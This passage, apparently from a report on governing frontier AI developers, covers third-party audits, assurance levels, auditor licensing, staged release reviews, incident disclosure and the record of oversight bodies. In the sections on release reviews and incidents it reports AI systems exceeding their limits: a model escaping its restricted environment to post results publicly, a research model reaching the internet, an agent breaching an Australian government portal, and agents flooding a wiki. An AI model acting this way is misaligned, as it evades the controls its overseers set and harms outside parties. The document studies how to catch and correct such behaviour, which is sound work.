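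Desai describes the hardest case, in which the auditor finds a serious security weakness and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. As with the safety team's findings, the developer should be able to correct factual errors and have its objections included beside the finding, but not change the conclusion. An arbitrator can settle arguments about access or what to leave out of the public version, but should not be able to delay the report to the committee.

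The committee then decides what to do about the finding, for example whether to repeat a test or hold back a release. It should be free to disagree with the auditor, since auditors make mistakes, but it should record its reasons.

A company can also put pressure on an auditor by threatening to sue. Most evaluators are tiny compared with the companies they examine, and one lawsuit over a report that hurt the share price could ruin them. The contract should rule out such claims if the auditor acted in good faith and kept the company's secrets. It should still hold the auditor liable for carelessness, because otherwise nobody might be responsible for a danger that both the company and the auditor missed.

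### How much assurance to buy

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit. The auditor believes most of what the company says at the lowest level and assumes that the company may be lying at the highest. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What it can find | What it can still miss |
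|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one model, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training records, full safety documents, staff from several departments | Careless work; selective reporting of good results; failures to follow procedures | Problems in areas it did not sample; secret training; sophisticated fraud |
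| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, decisions and relevant messages | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampering with hardware |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

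The levels measure the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, it projected that the second level would become practical by the middle of the year. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for the third level and late 2027 for the fourth, but only if large investments began soon.

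The accord doesn't specify a level of audit, so a three-week test of one model could satisfy it. A leading developer's committee should ask for a second-level audit in the first year, which costs about $1 million and which such a company can easily afford. Nobody has yet shown that second-level audits catch more serious problems than cheaper ones do, but they look for selective reporting and ignored procedures, which a board committee can't easily detect itself.

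### Who can do the work now

Auditors are harder to find than the money to pay them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people, had 15 to 20.

METR has come closest to a real audit. In 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the company's work. The review covered the report's methods and the evidence behind its conclusions, and the paper counts it among the first audits at level 1. METR has also read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. METR's analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max drew on private statements from OpenAI about the models it expected to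 build next.

These reviews are useful, but the reviewers had limited access. According to the paper, in the deepest outside reviews up to then, reviewers had tested models through an ordinary connection, including some versions without safeguards. They had also received a few internal documents, the models' written reasoning, private assurances from the company and a single staff interview. One interview can't show how a company of thousands makes decisions. Evaluators also depend on the company's goodwill for access to the next model, so even those who take no fee may be reluctant to publish harsh findings.

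Government institutes don't depend on developers for money. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Both it and its smaller American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found problems before release that developers then fixed. They can also use secret information about weapons that private firms can't see. But they mostly test models and safeguards, not whether a company follows its own rules, and governments struggle to match the salaries AI companies pay.

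The American government has since taken a larger role in testing. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a 2026 executive order on government review of powerful models before release. An earlier draft, which industry objected to, allowed 90 days for the review, and the signed order allows 30. Thirty days is enough for many tests of dangerous abilities, but a level 2 audit takes months.

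The accounting and security firms entering the field know how to check records and controls but often lack people who can test a frontier model. Desai points to a joint service from the American accountants' professional body and the AI Underwriting Company, which combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. For a frontier developer, the most practical arrangement is probably a lead auditor that signs the report and hires specialists, for instance an accounting firm working with METR or a biosecurity laboratory.

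None of the accord's six signatories seems to have named its auditor by early December 2026. If all six want experienced people at once, some will have to accept a weaker firm or a narrower audit. The European code of practice requires its signatories to have independent outside evaluations, but exempts those that can't find a qualified evaluator. A company that uses this exemption should show which evaluators it asked and why they declined.

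### Who sets the standards and licenses auditors

A company can currently hire anyone it likes and call the result an independent audit. The three remedies under discussion differ mainly in how much power the government would have.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create their own standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that it would have no government oversight and that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that earlier discussions concerned common safety standards for the most powerful systems. The body might also set checkpoints that developers must pass as their models improve. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed tying more advanced abilities to requirements such as evaluations and audits.

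The three companies know better than anyone how to test frontier models, and they could agree on a standard long before Congress passes a law. Shared rules would also reduce the fear that a careful company will lose customers to a careless one. But the companies would be setting the standards they have to meet, and they could choose tests they already pass or rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Without a regulator's backing, the body could do little about a member that ignored it or a developer that never joined. If the companies go ahead, people from outside the industry should hold most of the votes, and the body should publish its standards along with the objections to them.

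Anthropic has also proposed a bill that would not require evaluators to hold a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The company had been circulating the confidential bill in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The article also reports that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

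There is a reasonable case for not requiring evaluators to be licensed. There are only a few hundred specialists, so a slow licensing system could leave developers with almost nobody to hire. Officials might also reward formal qualifications, which would suit large accounting firms better than a small group of researchers with unusual skills. The required methods could be out of date within a year. But without licences, a company can go from one evaluator to the next until it finds a lenient one, and no authority can ban an evaluator that approves everything.

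The third approach is for a government to approve private verifiers. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not become law that year, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm from their models, which would have given them a reason to volunteer. The danger was that verifiers might compete for customers by being easy to satisfy, so that a developer could gain legal protection through a shallow audit.

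Brundage and colleagues would instead create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects financial auditors. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An auditor would then have more to lose from a dishonest report than from an angry client. But such a body would take time to build, and the AI industry or a government with political aims might gain control of it. Licences alone would not be enough, since Arthur Andersen was fully licensed when it approved Enron's accounts.

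The best compromise is probably to license only the lead auditor, who signs the report, and let unlicensed specialists work under that auditor's supervision. This would keep scarce researchers in the field and still give the authorities someone to punish. The licensing body should spend most of its effort repeating a sample of audits, since the Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors are more honest when someone may check their work.

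A committee choosing an auditor this month can't wait for these bodies, but it can ask candidates to meet AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and other evaluators founded in December 2025. The standard covers independence, access and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. Evaluators wrote it for themselves and nobody enforces it, so the committee should also ask each candidate for an earlier report that displeased a client and call that client to discuss it.

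## Reviewing a model before release and responding to incidents

An oversight body should review a frontier model at least three times: before a large training run, before staff use the model in their work, and before release. It also needs to review serious incidents soon after they happen, and the safety framework once a year. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed work for safety reasons in 2026, but no public account shows that an oversight body ordered any of these pauses or delays.

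### The five reviews

| Review | Documents that come in | Question to answer | Possible decisions | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Forecast of the model's abilities; security plan; results that would stop the run | If the model turns out as capable as the developers hope, can the company contain it? | Start, start with stops for testing, or wait | The forecast and the stopping conditions |
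| Before staff use the model | Test results so far; list of systems the model can reach; monitoring plan | What could the model damage inside the company, and who would notice? | Allow, allow for a small group, or keep the model in its test environment | Who may use it, for what and until when |
| Before public release | Safety case; internal safety team's objections; auditor's note | Is the evidence good enough for this version and these users? | Approve, approve with conditions, or refuse | Exact version, vote, reasons, conditions and dissents |
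| After an incident | Timeline; account of what failed; proposed fixes | Could the same thing happen elsewhere, and may the work restart? | Restart, restart in part, or stay stopped | When each person learned of it; evidence for the restart |
| Yearly, on the safety framework | The year's decisions, incidents and exceptions; changes in the law | Would these rules have caught what went wrong this year? | Keep, amend, or seek outside advice | Each change and the reason for it |

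Delaying a model is easiest before training, because once a company has spent months of computing time on it, everyone involved wants to use it. Companies will be most tempted to skip the pre-training review, though, because there is no model to test yet. The committee can take many of the stopping conditions from the company's own policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if worrying abilities emerge before the safeguards are ready.

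Part-time directors can manage the workload. With a major release about every 110 days and three reviews per model, they would do about ten reviews a year, in addition to handling incidents.

### Why a review at release comes too late

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some employees started using a model that could work alone for very long periods, it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not caught. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it got out of its restricted environment and submitted them to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

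That leak did little harm because it revealed only a better way to train a small language model. But the same behaviour could have exposed customers' data, and a committee that met only before public releases would not have met to discuss it.

The version of a model that staff use can also have access to more systems than the public version. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, models in internal use can have access to the internet and the company's chat system, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already addresses danger before release by requiring safeguards for any model in development that reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it.

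California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The committee should receive the full assessment at the same time.

A review strict enough to ban internal use could leave customers to find a model's failures. OpenAI points out that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and its staff found the new failures by using the model. Instead of a ban, the committee can allow 50 named employees to use the model for two weeks, with monitoring and no access to customer data, and ask for a report before anyone else gets access.

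### How to read a safety case

The main document for a release review is the safety case, the developer's written argument that the model is safe enough to release. In it, the developer has to explain what the test results mean together, so directors can check each step of the argument rather than interpret the results themselves.

Suppose a developer argues that criminals can't get much help from its model because a filter blocks 99% of requests for help with hacking. That sounds excellent, but a criminal can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

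1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The filter alone is therefore not enough. If the company also closes an account after ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The argument then depends on the monitoring that closes accounts, so the directors should ask how quickly it works and whether a criminal can open another account. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but someone who finds a request that works will use it again.

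A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying in the cold. They felt managers wanted them to prove the launch was unsafe. They could not, and the company withdrew its objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

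But people can write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had missed serious dangers because they assumed that a type of aircraft that had flown for decades was safe.

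AI developers are at an early stage with this method. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

Directors who have time to read only one part of a safety case should read the part on what would make it wrong. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. A committee can use these conditions to tell when to reopen its decision.

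### A release in 30 days

A hypothetical developer plans to release a model called Heron on Tuesday, 16 March 2027. Its safety framework requires much stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more on a hacking test. The release needs approval from the five-member board committee, which must decide within ten working days of receiving a complete file.

| Date | What happens | Pressure to go faster |
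|---|---|---|
| Mon 1 March | Heron scores 47. The testers think two more weeks of work could add 1 to 5 points. | The head of product wants to record a pass, which would avoid the need for stronger safeguards. |
| Thu 4 March | The head of research submits a safety case that treats Heron as if it had crossed the threshold. It relies on a filter and on monitoring. | The writers had three days and reused parts of the last model's case. |
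| Tue 9 March | The internal safety team objects that engineers tested the filter on an older version of Heron, and that nobody reads monitoring alerts at weekends. | A manager asks the team to call these "suggestions". |
| Thu 11 March | The auditor confirms the score but notes that it did not see the training records, so it can't rule out that Heron trained on the test questions. The file is complete, and the committee has until 25 March. | The company offers the auditor the records "after launch". |
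| Mon 15 March | The committee's chair moves the meeting forward to Wednesday. | The chief executive had asked for a vote by email that night, because a rival may launch on Thursday. |
| Wed 17 March | The committee approves the release by four votes to one, on two conditions. The filter must block 99% of test requests on the final version, and someone must read alerts at all hours. | Executives ask to certify the fixes themselves. The committee gives that job to the safety team. |
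| Fri 19 March | The fifth member files a written dissent. | A colleague suggests leaving it out to show unity. |
| Mon 22 March | On the final version, the filter blocks only 96% of requests. | The head of product proposes launching on Tuesday and improving the filter later that week. |
| Thu 25 March | Engineers have improved the filter. The safety team tests it with new requests, and it blocks 99%. | Engineers want to reuse the old requests, which would be quicker. |
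| Sat 27 March | The team sets off a false alarm at 3 a.m. An employee responds in 11 minutes. | A manager offers the new staff rota as sufficient proof. |
| Mon 29 March | The team confirms both fixes in writing, and the chair informs the other members. | None |
| Tue 30 March | The company releases the version named in the approval. | None |

The most dangerous request came on the first day, when the testers put Heron at 48 to 52. If the company had recorded a pass, its executives could have argued that the ordinary safeguards were enough. OpenAI's governance framework treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

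The failed fix shows why the safety team had to repeat the test. The safety case had relied on a figure from a version that no customer would use. If the filter blocks 96% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten gets past it is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, compared with about 10% if it blocks 99%.

The dissenting member wanted to wait until the auditor had seen the training records. That was reasonable, and another committee might have agreed. A dissent is more useful if the member also states what would prove it right, for example that someone outthe company will get a score above 55 from Heron by the end of June. The member can then compare the prediction with what happened.

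Heron came out two weeks late, largely because the company had chosen the date before it had the test results. If the company had begun the file in February, it could have made the same fixes and still launched on time.

### OpenAI's pauses and staged reviews

OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and a safety review must clear both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the Safety Advisory Group may check them. The published description doesn't require the group to check a decision, or the committee to vote on it, before a model moves to the next stage.

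OpenAI adopted this arrangement after pausing some of its training that summer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. The reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking abilities. The statement does not mention the board or its committee, though OpenAI had said that the committee would oversee the investigation of the break-in.

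Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. She argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, rather than pause for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but said that market pressure would affect how long it lasted. An oversight body could help by writing down the standard at the start of a pause, before commercial pressure builds.

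CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back in late September, "didn't quite meet the bar". There is no public evidence that the committee made the decision to hold it back.

OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to look at it three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours.

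In August, OpenAI said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. If that rule applied to this alert, staff acted roughly two hours late. OpenAI now has a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order. A committee reviewing the incident should ask what the staff were discussing in those two hours, and whether anyone was afraid to stop an expensive run.

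### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better evidence that the model would behave as intended. The delay did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the delay, which doesn't say whether the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust took part in the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the safety officer approves such training decisions.

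This is close to the first table's review before training, because the company compared its safeguards with the model it was about to build and decided to wait. But outsiders can't tell what standard the safeguards must meet in January, or who will decide whether they meet it.

The benefit of the delay is also open to dispute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, presumably because other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the group considers the delay a step in the right direction but too small, and that reducing the risk enough would take many years of slowdown. The six weeks could still be useful if Anthropic uses them to secure the weights, since a thief could copy a poorly guarded model on its first day.

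As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make AI more capable). This addresses the problem of internal use and leaves time to find faults before a model helps build its successor, but only if someone tests the model during the wait. An oversight body could make the wait more useful by asking for a report on the tenth day and having the power to extend the wait. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could tell the body what tests the company ran.

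### Who can stop and restart the work

During an incident, the employee on duty, the head of the safety team and the chief executive should each be able to stop a model without asking anyone, because a committee is too slow. Restarting the model should require more than one person. Employees will hesitate to order a halt if a mistake could damage their career, so the company should also promise never to punish anyone for a false alarm made in good faith.

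The company should tell the committee's chair about a serious incident within about an hour, and the other members within a day. These first messages can be two sentences long. If the company waits until it understands what happened, the directors may first hear about it from the news.

The committee decides whether to restart, or two of its members do if the decision is urgent, because the team whose work has stopped will be eager to resume. OpenAI has used two good practices. After the Hugging Face break-in, it examined each kind of research work separately and restarted only what met the new requirements. Before it gave staff access to its long-running model again, it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved to check whether the new safeguards worked. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The set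 of situations was small, though, and a committee should have someone else judge how serious any misses are.

### When to tell the authorities

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

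A committee reviewing such a case needs to know when the breach happened and when anyone at the company first knew about it, because failures of monitoring and failures of communication need different fixes. If nobody noticed for three months, the monitoring failed, but if employees knew in June, the company failed to pass the information on.

The law may not have required an earlier report. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours. The European code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent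 that enters a foreign government's website and does little damage might not qualify.

A developer therefore needs its own rule, such as telling the owner of any outside system within 24 hours of suspecting that a model entered it without permission. The owner may need to check for stolen data or close a gap that others could use. Companies may object that early reports are often wrong and that publicity can help attackers. These are reasons to delay a public announcement, but they don't justify delaying a private call to the owner.

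Public disclosure can wait longer, but the people responsible for an incident should not decide how long. On 5 September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that outside researchers had published their findings the day before, after counting about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. Later that month, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

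Any OpenAI employee can now propose an incident for publication, and the company investigates safeguard failures even if they caused no harm. If staff disagree about whether to publish, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints that group, so the board committee should at least see every proposal the group rejects and its reasons for rejecting it.

Wei and Heim, who study AI policy, say that the main choices in designing an incident reporting system include how to treat near misses and anonymous reports. An internal system should accept both, but authorities may prefer a narrower rule, because a serious report could be missed among hundreds of trivial ones.

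### The yearly review of the safety framework

OpenAI's governance framework calls for an assessment at least once every 12 months. Its lawyers oversee the process, the board committee sees any material changes, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. This makes changes visible, but lawyers tend to focus on whether the document satisfies the law, so the committee should also ask the internal safety team which rules people argued about during the year and which incidents the framework did not provide for.

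Some changes can't wait for the yearly review. For example, a new kind of attack may require a new test within days. The committee should allow such changes at any time if they make the rules stricter. A change that loosens a threshold should not apply to any model that the company has already started testing. Otherwise, executives could respond to a score of 51 by raising the threshold to 55.

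## Checking whether the body works

An oversight body works if the company makes some decisions differently because the body exists. That is hard to observe, so people tend to check whether the body has a charter, independent members and regular meetings. Evidence from accounting, medical research, data protection and banking suggests that a body can have all of these and still fail. Reviewers can learn more by asking what the body has changed and whether any member understands the subject well enough to object.

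### Audit committees and false accounts

Researchers have studied audit committees more than any other kind of oversight body, because false accounts eventually leave a public record. In 1996, the accounting scholar Mark Beasley compared 75 American companies that had published fraudulent accounts with 75 similar companies that had not. The companies without fraud had a larger share of outside directors on their boards, but having an audit committee made no significant difference to the likelihood of fraud.

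Later studies looked at who sat on the committee. In 2002, April Klein examined 692 sets of annual accounts from large American companies for unusual adjustments, which can mean that managers are manipulating profits. The adjustments were largest where outside directors were a minority on the board or the audit committee. Wholly independent committees had no clear advantage over mostly independent ones.

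Two studies of companies that had to correct their published accounts reached different results on the independence of audit committees. In 2004, Lawrence Abbott, Susan Parker and Gary Peters matched 88 such companies with 88 others and found fewer corrections where the committee was independent and met at least four times a year. In 2005, Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha compared 159 pairs and found no link between corrections and independence. Both teams found fewer corrections where the committee had a member with financial expertise.

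These studies do not prove that good committees prevent false accounts, since careful companies may choose better directors. But the results support giving at least one seat on an AI safety committee to someone who can read test results critically, and they give little reason to reject a good candidate just to make the committee wholly independent. Nobody can repeat these studies for AI soon, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and there is no agreed way to identify a badly judged release, as there is for false accounts when a company has to correct them.

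### The study that should have failed

In 2009, staff of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, invented a company, a researcher and a medical licence, and submitted a fictitious surgical gel to three American medical research boards. One board approved it (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). The test is unusual because the investigators knew the right answer in advance. They chose commercial boards that asked for relatively little paperwork, so the result doesn't show how often boards fail in general.

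The two boards that objected asked for supporting documents. One wanted the results of animal tests that the proposal mentioned, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. The third board accepted a false statement that regulators had already cleared the gel, although a search of a public database would have found no clearance. It called the gel "probably very safe" and approved the study by seven votes to none. None of the three boards questioned the forged medical licence.

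The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the record of a hearing on the test, adds that the approving board's chair had voted without reading the full proposal. The company's staff could have checked the study at any time, but had no reason to until Congress asked for the company's documents five months later. They then worked out within hours that the study was a sham.

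A congressman at the hearing said the company's records showed that the board had approved all 356 proposals it considered in five years, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. The company's chief executive disputed the figures, saying that the board had approved more studies than that and that later audits had overturned some approvals.

If the figures are right, they are damning. Suppose that only 2% of proposals deserved rejection, and that a careful board would have caught them all. The chance of 356 approvals in a row would be

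0.98³⁵⁶ ≈ 0.08%.

An AI safety committee makes only a few decisions, perhaps ten a year. Even if it should refuse one in ten on average, a committee that works properly has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of going a year without refusing anything. An outsider can therefore learn very little about a new committee from a lack of refusals, and has to look for smaller effects, such as a repeated test or an added safeguard.

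A developer could copy the investigators' method. Once a year, the external auditor could put a deliberate fault in a practice file, such as test results from an earlier version of the model, and see whether the committee notices. Members should know that such exercises happen, and the auditor should reveal the fault before anyone acts on the file. The exercise would give better evidence of members' attention than any charter can, but it can't show whether they would stand up to the chief executive over a real release.

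The approving board later closed, but the wider system changed less. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that two federal agencies oversaw about 2,300 boards. One agency averaged about 133 inspections a year, and the other aimed for three or four routine ones. Neither had assessed how well the boards' reviews protect patients, partly because nobody had a validated way to measure this. Medical research has had these boards for about half a century, so AI developers are unlikely to have a reliable way to measure how well their own committees work soon.

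### Data protection officers

In 2023, five years after the GDPR took effect, 25 national authorities checked whether data protection officers had the resources, access to top management and freedom from conflicting duties that the regulation requires. They questioned organisations and their officers, and received more than 17,000 replies.

A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports that most data protection officers said they had the necessary skills, clear tasks and the ability to act independently. The Board, which brings the national authorities together, considered this encouraging. But its *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) also lists obstacles, including too little money or staff, other duties that conflict with the role, and too little reporting to the highest level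 of management.

The survey relied on what people said about their own organisations, and an officer who has given up objecting may still feel independent. The authorities chose respondents in different ways, so the replies don't give a reliable percentage for Europe as a whole, but they do show that some organisations ignore even a legal duty to provide resources. Most AI safety officers have no legal right to resources, so when a company promises "adequate resources", it is worth asking how many people and how much money that means.

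A regulator could run the same exercise for AI with much less effort. California's attorney general could send the same questionnaire separately to the safety officer and the committee chair at every large frontier developer, and compare their answers.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. It had a risk committee of directors, an internal audit team and federal supervisors, but for about eight months of 2022 it had no chief risk officer. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure, which the Fed published that April.

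The vacancy probably did not cause the collapse. In 2020 and 2021, when it still had a chief risk officer, the bank bought most of the long-term bonds that later ruined it. But the review describes a wider failure. Directors did not receive adequate information about the bank's risks and did not hold executives to account for managing them. Executives' pay depended on short-term profits and the share price, with no measure of risk. When the bank's model showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank too much, managers changed the model's assumptions. An AI developer would do the same if it raised a risk threshold after one of its AI models crossed it.

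The bank failed even though its risk committee had been meeting more often. The committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, according to the bank's report to shareholders. The number of unresolved problems was a better warning sign. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

The Federal Reserve also blamed its own staff, who had criticised the bank's board, risk management and internal audit in May 2022 but did not force changes quickly enough. Frontier developers have no supervisors with that kind of access, so a vacancy or a growing list of overdue fixes could go unnoticed for longer. However, a developer that finds a fault in a model it still controls can usually withdraw the model, whereas a bank has only hours to respond to a run.

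### How AI developers score

The most detailed public comparison of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in their own areas, and the institute averaged the grades.

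Two of the six areas concern oversight. This table also includes the institute's separate score for each company's whistleblowing policy.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety framework | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 4.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.5 |
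| xAI | F | D | 1.0 |
| Z.ai | F | D- | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.5 |

Three of the four indicators in the governance grade concern whistleblowing, so the grade measures oversight bodies less than its name suggests. The fourth covers the company's legal structure, and the evidence for the two leading companies was old. For Anthropic, the institute reused its summer 2025 entry, which doesn't mention that a director elected by the trust had resigned in May 2026, leaving a seat empty. The OpenAI entry came from the previous winter. Its one sentence on the Safety and Security Committee omits the committee's power to halt a release and its chair's testimony in May about using that power.

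The institute gave no points for any part of a whistleblowing policy it had no information about, so a zero can mean that a company has no policy or that it doesn't publish one. A high score also doesn't show that a policy works in practice. Reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their policies. All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work, for example by counting reports and cases of retaliation.

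The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades for judging an oversight body. The reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of executives, and found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases. xAI's framework names no decision-maker, advisory body or audit body.

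In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that supplied the institute's indicators for safety frameworks, separately scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, some of them on governance. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These criteria make it easier to see why one company scored higher than another, but they still measure what a company has written down, and neither SaferAI nor the institute can observe a committee meeting.

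### Ten questions to ask

A director can answer most of these questions by asking for the documents, and a regulator may be able to demand them. A journalist will have to rely on published frameworks, company filings, court records and interviews, but can report which questions the company refused to answer.

| Question | Evidence that counts | Sign of a body in name only |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has it ever refused or changed anything? | A dated record of what management proposed, what the body required and what happened next | Nobody can name a case |
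| 2. Must a release wait for its approval? | The clause in its charter or contract, including what happens if it misses a deadline | Silence counts as consent |
| 3. How often does it meet, and when? | Meeting dates set beside the dates of training runs, releases and incidents | It meets quarterly, whatever the company is about to release |
| 4. Does it have its own budget and staff? | A sum it can spend without permission, and people who work only for it | Executives' staff write all its papers |
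| 5. Who can dismiss its members? | Bylaws or a trust agreement that list the grounds for removal | The chief executive can, or the documents don't specify anyone |
| 6. Do members gain from a launch? | A list of members' shares, fees and grants, including money paid to their employers | The company calls them independent but publishes no list |
| 7. Can any member challenge the test results? | Relevant technical work, and minutes in which a member's question led to another test | Members depend on the model's developers to explain the results |
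| 8. What does it learn without management's help? | A right to see records and talk to staff, and the date it heard about the last serious incident | It heard about the incident from the news |
| 9. Do the problems it finds get fixed? | A list of open problems with their original deadlines | Deadlines keep moving, or nobody keeps a list |
| 10. Who acts if the company ignores or weakens it? | A named court, regulator or trust that must hear about changes to its powers | The board can rewrite its charter without telling anyone |

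The first question matters most, but its answer can mislead. A body may have refused nothing because executives stopped bringing it bad proposals, which would be a success. A reviewer can distinguish this from a rubber stamp by comparing early drafts of a release plan with the version the body received. If executives added safeguards because they expected objections, the drafts and emails should show it. A refusal can also mislead if management had already decided to delay the release and let the body take the credit.

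Question 3 is useful only together with the others, as Silicon Valley Bank's 18 meetings show. A committee that met two days before a release and again after an incident has probably done more than one that met monthly to hear presentations.

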